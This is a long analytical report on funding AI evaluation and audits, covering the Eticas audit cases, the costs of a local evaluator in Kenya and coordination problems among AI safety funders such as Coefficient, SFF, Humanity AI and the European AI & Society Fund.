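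Eticas carried out the best-documented audits on the list, and two of them had very different outcomes. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned one of the two, on a hospital warning system in Brazil called Robot Laura, and published it in 2021. Eticas analysed 2,874 patient records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's alerts were correct for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. It also missed a disproportionate number of young women who were deteriorating. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about these disparities.

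The other audit examined a Latin American government's system for identifying children at risk, which used 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. The system's headline accuracy score was 0.94 out of 1, but at the threshold that triggered an alert, it detected only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. About three in 1,000 children were separated, so in a city with 100,000 children, the system would miss about 80 of the 300 separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data.

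Eticas delivered the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe its findings without naming the country, and do not know whether the government acted on any of them. The international institution that funded the system had prompted the audit. Although the audit had a paying customer and a competent auditor, the public learned nothing from it for six years.

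Eticas's 13 lighter assessments for Germany's GIZ went more smoothly. Development teams shared their code, data and models, and many of the problems were easy to fix at an early stage. The advice for an app that estimates coffee yields in Uganda included balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' names before releasing any records. Teams that followed such advice gained no certificate, no advantage in public contracts and no better chance of funding.

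### Where does the capacity go?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that "capacity follows funded demand". Few people will train as auditors in countries that have no work for them. Every Eticas project in the paper began because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it, and none because a law or a grant required it. They therefore want funders to attach five conditions to money for AI systems:

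- Independent evaluation is compulsory, in proportion to the system's power over people, from design through to use, and the deployment budget pays for it.
- Evaluators study what happens to people and not just how the model performs, with help from communities and local experts.
- Funders add AI risks to the checks they already make on applicants and to their existing impact evaluations.
- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
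- Spending goes to open tools and data that work with any company's models.

The fourth condition would have prevented the suppression of the child-welfare audit, and it costs almost nothing. Some evidence also suggests that conditions work. In 2005, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials as a condition of publication, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. New York City's law requiring employers to commission bias audits of hiring software is a less encouraging example, since fewer than 5% of the employers it covers published one.

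Eticas would benefit from these conditions. The paper comes from its nonprofit arm, but its commercial arm sells audits to governments and companies. Galdon Clavell is also president of an association of algorithmic auditors whose founding leaders all come from North America, Britain and the EU. If several large funders adopted the five conditions next year, Eticas would be one of the few organisations with a record of such work in Africa and Latin America. The paper discloses these interests, and they do not make its argument wrong.

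Galdon Clavell and Magaard insist that the regions where AI systems operate must have the capacity to evaluate them. However, they treat this as a general principle behind the five conditions rather than as a condition itself, and they propose no way to enforce it. They also do not say who should choose the evaluator. If the organisation deploying the system chooses, the result is another auditee-pays model, and local auditors could end up selling false reports, as auditors did in Gujarat.

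Eticas's history suggests that demand for audits does build capacity, but in the organisation that carries them out. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that audits are inexpensive for Eticas because its staff learned where to look from several hundred earlier ones. Five years after the Robot Laura report, they know of no other fully published audit of its kind in Latin America. The free guide from the GIZ assessments should make the next assessment cheaper, but they name no local organisation that has since used it without Eticas.

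The two explanations are therefore compatible. Whether an audit happens depends largely on demand, but the organisation that controls how it is run is the one that can do the next. Grant conditions would probably bring most of the early business to Northern firms, because they have the staff and references that cautious funders look for.

A gradual handover seems more sensible than requiring a local evaluator to lead from the first day, which might produce weak audits or a local company that signs reports written elsewhere. A foreign firm could lead the first audit while a local team runs the tests on computers it controls. The local team could lead the second, and by the third the foreign firm would only re-check a sample, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The contract should let the local team keep the data and code, repeat the tests and publish separately. Adan and colleagues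 want similar rights for countries that take part in joint testing.

Some local demand already exists. iAfrica reports that the Masakhane African Languages Hub, with money from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, Canada's IDRC and Britain, has offered grants that cover studies benchmarking AI in real use. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes a new centre for AI standards that aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) records that in February Kenya's Senate received a bill with testing requirements. If it passes, Kenyan evaluators could have customers whose demand does not depend on foreign donors.

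### What a standing team would need

Adan and colleagues say that a lasting evaluator needs a permanent team, dedicated computing power and a mandate of several years, but they do not estimate what these would cost. The table gives an estimated yearly cost for a small team in a city such as Nairobi or Kampala, assuming that each employee costs $50,000 a year with taxes and benefits and that a GPU rents for $3 an hour. The last two costs in the table are also assumptions.

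| Need | Minimum | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A director, two engineers, a specialist in a field such as health, a languages lead and a finance manager | $300,000 |
| Computing | 8,760 GPU-hours, and tests of ten commercial models at AfroBench's price | $51,000 |
| Annotators, translators and site visits | Part-time help for each evaluation | $40,000 |
| Office, security and legal advice | 20% of staff costs | $60,000 |
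| **Total** | | **$451,000** |

A team of six is close to the minimum. The joint exercise on agents credits four people from Kenya and about 12 from Singapore. The Kenyans wrote tasks, translated and annotated, while Singapore also ran the tests and led the analysis. The finance manager would write the financial reports that donors such as IDRC require.

The computing time would be enough to run one chip all year, or eight chips for about six and a half weeks, which is more useful for large open models. It is 77 times what Sunbird used for its Kinyarwanda experiment, but long tests of AI agents could still exhaust it quickly. Pay is the bigger uncertainty, because good engineers in Nairobi can work remotely for foreign companies. If staff cost twice as much, the total would rise to about $810,000.

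Three years of funding would probably be too short, because the team would spend much of the first year hiring and building tests and would have to start looking for new money in the third. Five years of core support would cost about $2.3 million at the lower salaries, which is what Epoch AI receives from Coefficient Giving roughly every five weeks.

Whether customers could then replace donors depends on how much AI there is to audit. At $50,000 per audit, the team would need to sell nine a year. If every funder of AI in poorer countries spent 1% of its money on audits, the total would support between seven and 13 such teams across the Global South, based on Galdon Clavell and Magaard's estimate of $350 million to $600 million in funding a year. Based on Rethink Priorities' figure of $33 million, the total would be too small to support one team.

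Governments could create far more evaluation work than donors can. One per cent of India's $1.25 billion AI mission would pay for nearly 28 years of one team's work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that their five conditions would work equally well in a procurement contract or a national budget. Foundations cannot impose the conditions there, but a good local evaluator would make it easier for a finance ministry to impose them.

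A foundation could test the two explanations more cheaply in Kenya. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's AI institute already has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and lacks only documented computing power of its own. Providing that would cost about $51,000 a year, based on the figures above. The foundation could offer to pay on condition that Kenya is allowed to run the Kiswahili part of the next joint exercise itself. If the institute then tested systems used by Kenyan ministries, control over infrastructure was probably the main obstacle. If the computers sat idle because no ministry wanted an audit, Galdon Clavell and Magaard would have the better explanation.

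## Why do funders duplicate some work and neglect other work?

A foundation that offers computing power to Kenya's AI institute might find that another funder has just made the same offer. If both pay, the institute may end up with more computing power than it can use, while an evaluation group elsewhere closes for lack of money.

Funding a second evaluation can be worthwhile. Suppose an evaluator misses a serious flaw in an AI model 20% of the time. If a second evaluator is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the chance that both miss the flaw is 4%. But if two funders pay the first evaluator for the same report, the chance stays at 20%. Teams that run the same benchmark will probably overlook the same flaw, so a funder that wants an independent check should pay for a different method.

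### Two funders and three projects

Two funders have $7 million each. An evaluation laboratory needs $8 million, a centre in the Global South needs $3 million, and a well-known think tank needs $3 million. Both funders value the laboratory's work at 12 points, the centre's at 5 and the think tank's at 4. Each project needs its full budget to go ahead, and extra money adds nothing. Together the funders have exactly enough for all three, but neither can pay for the laboratory alone.

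| What the funders do | Laboratory gets | Centre gets | Think tank gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree a joint plan | $8m | $3m | $3m | 21 |
| Each back the laboratory and the think tank | $8m | $0 | $6m | 16 |
| Each back only the two small projects | $0 | $6m | $6m | 9 |

In the second case, each funder gives $4 million to the laboratory and $3 million to the think tank, perhaps because neither has heard of the centre. The think tank receives twice what it can use. Sharing information fixes this. Once one funder learns of the centre and of the other funder's plan, it can move its $3 million to the centre, and the total rises from 16 to 21.

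The third case is harder to fix. Each funder doubts that the other will back the laboratory, so it pays for the two small projects in full. Of their combined $14 million, $6 million duplicates the other's grants and $2 million goes unspent, which together would have covered the $8 million the laboratory needed. Neither funder can fix this alone, because its entire $7 million would still leave the laboratory $1 million short. Talking may not help either, since a funder can agree that the laboratory is the best project and still fear that the other will back out. They need a commitment, such as a promise by each to give $4 million if the other does the same.

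Real budgets are more flexible than this, since a laboratory with half its money could hire half its staff. Real funders also disagree about what projects are worth, which gives them a reason to hide their plans from each other.

### When one gift replaces another

Displacement happens when one funder's grant causes another to give less to the same recipient, so the recipient gains less than the full grant. In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, the charity evaluator GiveWell describes a case it faced in 2014. GiveWell thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, could make good use of $6.3 million. A donor who had told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI thought the figure was $8.3 million.

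If GiveWell had counted that gift towards its own target, it would have recommended $1 million less from everyone else, and SCI would have raised about $6.3 million with or without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, the total could have reached $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between the two, at $6.8 million. This was a fair compromise, but the gift raised SCI's income by about $500,000, half of what it could have added if the donor had kept quiet.

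Funders also have a reason to wait for others to pay. *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors who share a favourite charity but have different second choices. Each funds its second choice, expecting the other to fund the favourite, so the favourite gets nothing. The laboratory in the example above went unfunded for the opposite reason, because the funders expected too little of each other.

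A large funder can also discourage smaller ones from giving. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali (2016) record the concern that individuals would have less reason to give if Good Ventures filled whatever gap they left. The large funder can avoid this by paying a fixed share of the gap, but *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that some displacement ("funging" in donors' slang) returns when gaps carry over from year to year.

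Suppose an evaluator has a funding gap of $10 million, and a large funder pays half of the remaining gap each year. The funder pays $5 million in the first year and $2.5 million in the second. If a small donor adds $1 million in the first year, the gap carried into the second year is only $4 million, and the large funder's second payment falls to $2 million. After two years the evaluator has received only $500,000 more than it would have without the small donor, half of what that donor gave.

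Displacement can be useful. If METR has enough money, a funder that steps back and supports a poorer evaluator is doing the right thing. Displacement causes harm when the money leaves the field, or when a funder steps back because of a gift that never arrives. Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund once announced it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised, and the figure no longer appears on the fund's website. A funder that had stepped back because of the announcement would have left a gap.

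Funders also misjudge how much they will fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million. The Freedom Track, one part of the round, accounted for $31 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Another funder relying on SFF's published estimates could have badly misjudged which groups needed help.

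### Copying a respected funder

A donor with no staff can sensibly rely on a funder that has dozens. But if five funders support a laboratory and four of them copied the first, outsiders may think the laboratory has passed five investigations when it has passed only one. Funders copy refusals too. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that other funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons. That is sensible advice, but it may also make funders suspicious of a group that one of them turned down by mistake.

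Copying could explain why the think tank in the example gets too much money and the centre gets none. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* argues that charities Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had chosen but not fully funded were attracting most individual donations, including money that might otherwise have started riskier new groups. This is plausible, because donors can rely on a well-known funder's approval without paying for their own investigation. But the paper does not count how many donors behaved this way.

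There is better evidence that AI safety funders share advisers and money. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the two donors behind SFF's main round, also finance Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom one of these funders rejects may therefore encounter some of the same people, or need money from the same donor, when applying to another. An adviser who works for two funders can also prevent waste by noticing when both are about to pay for the same work.

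Some grantmakers openly rely on other people's opinions. An SFF recommender told the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, that they had judged its application mainly on what people there said. That may well have been wise for someone who didn't know Washington, but it also means that a few well-connected people there could influence several funders at once.

### One over-optimistic funder

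More funders make it more likely that at least one will back a harmful project, and one can be enough for it to go ahead. An auditor with poor methods could give false reassurance about dangerous models, for example, or a biosecurity group could publish test results that help someone make a weapon. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one. Manifund's main table lists 13 funders. If that many judged the project independently, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 75%.

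The real risk is lower if funders tell each other why they refused a grant, but often they don't. In a discussion under his article *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026), a managing director at Coefficient, said he knew specific information that made him pessimistic about some of SFF's recent grantees. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions. A reader suggested that Coefficient share some of its reasons with SFF. Coefficient may have promised people confidentiality, but other funders can't take its concerns into account if they never hear them.

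In 2026 SFF invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms were in dispute. The panel cannot veto grants, which is probably right, because a veto would let the most pessimistic member block a good project. SFF has named only four of the nine, and one of those, FAR.AI, has received SFF money.

Having many independent funders also helps good projects get funded when most funders misjudge them. If each funder has only a 30% chance of recognising an unusual but valuable project, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 13 will. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety research group. It received its first $143,000 in 2023 from four people to whom Manifund had given budgets to spend as they chose. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, the organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund chose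 this success for an appeal for donations, so a fair test would also count the early grants that achieved nothing or did damage.

Even grants by careful funders can remain in dispute for years. A commenter on lukeprog's article said Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Others might think OpenAI would have grown just as quickly without the grant.

### What the grant records show

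The clearest documented duplication is among the databases that funders use to avoid duplicating work. *Announcing Trace* lists five similar collections of grant data and explains that Manifund built a sixth, Trace, because none was comprehensive enough. One of the five, grantmaking.ai, is also housed at Manifund. Trace mainly records past grants (more than 4,500, from over 700 funders), while grantmaking.ai aims to have organisations report how much money they have left. But Manifund lists grantmaking.ai among the sources for Trace, so the two projects partly maintain the same information.

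Records also confirm that funders often support the same organisations. Many of SFF's latest grantees had previously received money from Coefficient, according to lukeprog. Shared funding is different from duplication, since two funders that each pay half of an evaluator's salaries have not paid for the same thing twice. Proving waste would require evidence that both grants paid for the same work, or that the second was more than the evaluator could use. A recipient's name, a sum and a subject label chosen by software are not enough to establish either.

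The records are also patchy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave an estimated $47 million, but only 9% of that is itemised in Trace. The suspicion that funders regularly pay for the same evaluation or report is therefore reasonable but unproven. The overlap may be smaller than people assume. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker once estimated that only about 10% of the stronger applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, another AI safety funder, had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

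Gaps are easier to document than duplication. In 2026 grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a $1 million round and funded 33 of them. Experienced reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. At its average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have cost $1.8 million, or about a tenth of 1% of what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give this year. Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's endorsement doesn't guarantee quality, but a few funders could easily have afforded to try them all.

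A group that no funder knows has few ways to get funding. Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's table accept general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly 8% of the total. Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of the total, invites proposals on subjects it has chosen, and some of its calls are broad. A centre in Nairobi whose work fitted none of these calls would have to be found by funders that search for grantees themselves, and few of those search in poorer countries.

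Even Coefficient, the largest funder, sees gaps in outside scrutiny. In May, lukeprog wrote that dozens of new projects needed to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying international agreements, and more specialised third-party auditors. This neglect has little to do with a shortage of money. Coefficient had received no good applications for many of the gaps it considered critical.

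### Too few grantmakers?

Coefficient's explanation is that it has too few people to find and check projects. lukeprog estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. When Hazell worked at Coefficient, he regularly saw it reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them in the queue, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

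Other evidence supports him. Open Philanthropy warned applicants to its AI governance call that it might pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate them. It later paused the call, partly to free staff to seek out projects themselves. FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers nominated by experts, because its capacity to evaluate is limited. This rule saves time but favours people the experts already know.

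The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, was not convinced. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. If Coefficient had money it could not place, why were they short of it? lukeprog declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons:

- A group may want to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
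- Its extra work may be useful, but less useful than Coefficient's other options.
- It may have acquired new needs soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot investigate every grantee again every few months.
- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

He added that some groups thought to be short of money had just received a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about. Only the last two reasons come from a shortage of staff. The first is a reasonable trade-off for independence, and the second is a judgement that other funders are free to reject. A small donor who sees an evaluator with a funding gap cannot tell which reason applies, so the donation might fill a real gap or add to a grant that Coefficient has already approved.

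Coefficient's high hiring standards cause part of the shortage of grantmakers. It extended its application deadline in May because too few people had applied, yet it received more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection letter that a reader later posted. lukeprog said that the teams often hire fewer people than planned because they won't take anyone below a high bar, partly to save managers' time. That could be prudent given the sums involved, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that each missing grantmaker leaves tens of millions of dollars idle. Even a mediocre hire who granted a third of that money well would seem to be worth a manager's time.

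Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, questioned the shortage of grantmakers with a rough calculation. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 make grants full-time, each grantmaker is responsible for only 28 people, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient employee replied that the number of people already in the field is the wrong comparison, because grantmakers spend much of their time bringing new people into it. If so, whether Coefficient needs many more staff depends on how well that recruiting works. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, said he had not seen evidence to justify confidence in the recruiting.

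There may also be a shortage of good projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its giving. But he wrote that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it had missed, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. More staff would ease this shortage only if they could create such projects.

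Funders can also move money with fewer full-time staff. SFF's 2026 round used 12 part-time recommenders to allocate $63 million, or about $5 million per recommender. The chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions, and left some recommended applications unfunded. Hazell said in June that AI safety funders already required less thorough investigations than they had a year earlier. Faster grants will probably fill some gaps, but they leave less time to check whether another funder has already paid for the same work.

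### Judgement without a scorecard

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after it failed to raise enough from the main AI safety funders. Its director then accused them of judging governance grants informally and favouring research over advocacy. He had previously worked on American homelessness services, where applicants could read in advance how many points each result would earn. Open Philanthropy wrote in its rejection letter that it doubted his group's "political aptitudes", but gave no scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund did score proposals, from −5 to +5, but did not publish what earned a high score.

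The director also looked at the professional backgrounds of grantmaking staff at five funders. He counted the equivalent of 19 people from academic-style research and five with experience of political advocacy. He argued that researchers were therefore funding other researchers, and estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

Funders have defensible reasons for working this way. A Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Another grantmaker feared that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocacy groups would arrange hundreds of useless ones. In its letter, Open Philanthropy also cited the tax rules, which make donations scarcer for the type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely. It had explained earlier that it concentrated on training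 people and on basic research, rather than on campaigns for particular measures, because it was uncertain which AI risks mattered most and what would reduce them.

The charge of informality is well documented. Even 80,000 Hours, which recommends grantmaking as a career, describes AI safety grantmakers as relying mostly on a mix of personal rules of thumb, "gut feeling", conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Nobody has shown that this produces worse choices than a scorecard would. The charge of bias against advocacy is weaker still. The count of backgrounds relied on public profiles and on weights for partial experience chosen by the director, who had just lost his funding. Donors do support some political work. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include liability laws and off-switches for AI, and philanthropic money helped pay for the campaign that stopped a moratorium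 on American states' AI laws.

Published criteria would help applicants, because a group that knew its advocacy work was unlikely to be funded could spend its time elsewhere. But if every funder used the same scorecard, they would all fund the same projects and overlook the same others. An evaluator in Kampala with no famous referees, for example, might lose points with every funder. Funders would probably reduce neglect more if each published its own criteria and they hired people with different backgrounds.

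### What applicants pay

Applicants do much of the extra work created by having many funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), written by the platform's founders, says that grantees answer the same questions on slightly different forms for five funding sources, and that each new funder has to assemble the same picture of the field from scratch. It cites no survey or count, and it promotes a product meant to solve the problem. The claim about forms is probably true of many small groups, but the number five is only an illustration.

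Applicants could still lose a lot of time. If each of the 581 applications to the platform's own $1 million round took five hours, applicants spent about 2,900 hours on them, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If the 548 unsuccessful applicants each filled in four more forms of the same length, those forms would take nearly 11,000 hours, or almost six years of work. Funders rarely see this lost time because it falls on unsuccessful applicants.

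Slow decisions encourage organisations to submit more applications. BlueDot Impact decides on its smallest grants in about five days. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its open calls, and SFF took more than five months between closing its main 2026 round and publishing the results. An evaluator with four months of salaries in the bank cannot wait for SFF's answer before applying elsewhere, so it applies to several funders at once. Those funders then investigate it at the same time, and each may wait to see whether another will pay.

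## How have funders tried to coordinate, and what does it cost them?

Funders that are each waiting to see whether another will pay could ask each other, which takes little effort but doesn't bind anyone. Binding arrangements take away some of each funder's control over its own money. The table lists seven methods of coordination, starting with those that take away the least control.

| Method | What a funder gives up | Problem it addresses | Example |
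|---|---|---|---|
| Shared grant register | Privacy about past grants | Missing information | Trace |
| Regular calls | Staff time, and some privacy about plans | Missing information | The European AI & Society Fund's briefings for funders |
| Common application | Its own form and questions | Repeated review | grantmaking.ai |
| Aligned giving | Some choice of subject | Missing information | Humanity AI members' own grants |
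| Matched or conditional grants | The right to keep the money once others have paid | Missing commitment | The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges |
| Lead funder | Its own investigation | Repeated review | Donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published advice |
| Pooled fund | The final choice of recipients | All three | The European AI & Society Fund |

A register mostly lists grants that funders have already made, so it would not have helped the two funders in the earlier example, who each abandoned an $8 million laboratory because they doubted the other. Regular calls can also cover plans. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) describes quarterly briefings at which funders exchange information. Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation, one of the fund's partners, told the fund that taking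 part had helped Hewlett work out where Europe fits in its own AI grantmaking. A foundation of Hewlett's size may benefit more from this information than from the grants.

A common application lets applicants apply to several funders with one form, but every funder still has to read it. Following a lead funder spares the other funders the reading as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond those its own funder paid for, so that other donors can use the research. Following such recommendations is efficient as long as outsiders know that the followers did no research of their own.

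Matched grants let a funder commit money on the condition that others give too. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced pledges under which Jaan Tallinn matches outside donations to a group at an agreed rate, up to a limit. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), these pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended that year. METR's $548,000 included a pledge of $428,000. To claim all of that pledge, METR had to raise $428,000 elsewhere if the rate was one to one, but only about $143,000 if Tallinn gave three dollars for each outside dollar.

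METR has since raised far more than that, so the condition probably had little effect on its other donors. A group with no other donors could end up with nothing. Matching works best for organisations between these extremes, and it works only if the funder would really keep the money when nobody matches it.

### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. It combines aligned giving with a pooled fund, and the two require very different things of members.

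Members have few obligations under the aligned part of the commitment. *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reported that each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts and humanities, work, and security. Each foundation still chooses its own recipients, so ten foundations funding education could all pick the same university. A member could also count a grant it would have made anyway. The founders promised "new investments", but without published figures for each foundation's earlier giving, outsiders cannot check how much is new.

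The members pool part of the money in a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit, manages for them. The MacArthur Foundation said at the launch that the fund would start making grants in 2026, but did not say how much of the $500 million would go through it.

The pooled part is small so far. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards, from May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, among them the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call. The $18 million is less than 4% of the pledge, and spending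 the pledge evenly would require $100 million a year.

Most of the pledge must therefore come from aligned grants, which are harder to add up. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight recipients, including the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics at $2 million each. Three of the eight, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center, also benefited from the pooled awards. These three and their projects account for about 40% of the money in the two sets of grants.

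This overlap may not be wasteful, since MacArthur paid AI Now to expand its work on national security and the pooled grant was for policy research on labour, climate and government. But a pooled fund is supposed to help foundations find groups they would have missed, and this one began by funding several groups its members already knew well.

The open call of 10 September 2026 looks like an attempt to correct that. Humanity AI invited American nonprofits working on education, labour or the arts to apply by 21 October, especially those that had never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. According to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, last up to three years and are paid upfront where feasible. Upfront payment matters to small groups that cannot cover salaries while they wait for an instalment.

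Setting up the pool took time, whereas a foundation making aligned grants could use the staff it already had. Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI's first executive director on 29 July in *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), more than nine months after the launch and two months after the first pooled grants. The five-year initiative was just over a year old when the open call closed.

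### How much of it reaches evaluation?

Very little of the money announced so far pays for testing AI systems. None of the first pooled grants has testing as its stated purpose. Among MacArthur's aligned grants, the closest are $1 million for the Pulitzer Center's network of journalists who investigate AI and $500,000 for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group to build AI infrastructure for civil society. The work funded by either grant could expose a harmful system, but it doesn't create a permanent team of evaluators.

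The MacArthur Foundation described Humanity AI's security priority as holding those who build and deploy AI to the highest standards, and gave driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples. An audit of a lending algorithm would fit this priority, but the open call covers only three of the five priorities and excludes security.

Evaluators can still apply through the other three. Humanity AI would fund technical work such as audit methods and evaluations "that center overlooked communities", but not projects that are mainly research. A union could probably get money to audit the software that sets its members' shifts, but a laboratory that tests whether AI agents can escape their developers' control would struggle to qualify. The largest possible grant, spread over three years, would pay for roughly one researcher at Transluce's advertised salaries.

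If a fifth of the open call went to evaluation, that would be $2 million, or 0.4% of the whole pledge. This would still be useful, because safety funders rarely pay for audits of the systems that schools and employers already use. The foundations' choice also follows from their aims, since they mainly worry that ordinary people have no say over AI, and a better benchmark would not change that.

### Two other pools

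The European AI & Society Fund is older and more fully pooled. The Network of European Foundations (NEF) hosts the fund, and its update, *State of Play* (2026), lists 18 partners and a 2026 budget of €3.5 million. The partners have supported organisations in 27 countries since 2020. The fund recently set aside €1.8 million to extend support for 14 of these organisations until the end of 2027, an average of about €129,000 each. Those groups needed one renewal decision rather than one from each partner.

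Much of the European AI & Society Fund's support is unrestricted, and it pays mainly for advocacy, legal work and investigations. This work can help evaluators indirectly. The fund says its grantees have won the right to see what is behind AI systems that run public services, and auditors can do little without that access. In 2025 it also offered grants specifically for work to hold companies, employers and governments accountable for AI, and funded 15 of the 325 proposals it received.

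The AI Safety Fund focuses more directly on evaluation but is less independent of AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The fund's main purpose was to develop better ways of testing powerful models for dangerous abilities. A shared fund makes sense for the companies because none wants to pay alone for test methods that its competitors can use for free.

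However, when a fund holds Packard's and OpenAI's money in the same account, an evaluator that refuses company money must refuse grants from the fund. METR could accept a grant directly from Packard, but taking the same money through a fund like this would break its own rule. The philanthropists could have kept their contributions in a separate account and used the same reviewers, which would have preserved most of the savings.

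### How SFF combines its recommenders' judgements

SFF pools opinions more than money. In early 2021 its process served two funders, Tallinn and the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). In 2024 and 2025 Tallinn was the only one, until Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The "S-Process", short for simulation process, turns the views of several people into one list of grants:

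1. An organisation sends in an application, which SFF accepts at any time. To be sure of a full review, it must first win a "speculation grant", an award that SFF can make before the round ends.
2. The funders choose between four and twelve recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve, with six in a main track and three each in tracks devoted to fairness and freedom.
3. Each recommender gives every application they assess a curve. It shows how valuable the first dollar would be, how quickly the value falls as the grant grows, and when more money would be useless.
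4. The recommenders argue about their curves over several meetings and revise them. Anyone with a conflict of interest stays out of the discussion of that applicant and cannot fund it.
5. The funder decides how far to trust each recommender, which determines how much money each one directs.
6. The software lets the recommenders take turns. In the 2021 version, each turn spent $1,000 on whichever application that recommender valued most at that point.
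7. The funder looks at the result and can change it.

Taking turns produces different grants from taking an average. Imagine three recommenders with $100,000 each and two applicants, a large think tank and a small evaluator. All three value the think tank's first dollar at 6 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $1 million. One values the evaluator's first dollar at 9 points, with the value falling to zero at $300,000, and the other two think the evaluator is worthless.

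When the funders take turns, the one who supports the evaluator gives it her whole $100,000, because she scores each additional dollar to it at 6 points or more. The other two give $200,000 to the think tank. If the software averaged the three funders' scores instead, the evaluator would get nothing, because its first dollar would be worth only 3 points, while the think tank's next dollar would still be worth 4.2 after it had received all $300,000.

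The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately designed its system to generally favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone supports, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In 2025, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was recommended for $1.6 million, and the three recommenders in the freedom track recommended all but $46,000 of it.

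SFF also runs a simulated recommender that does use the average, and it directed about a tenth of the money in 2025. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. Without the simulated recommender, an evaluation group that most recommenders like but none likes best might get very little.

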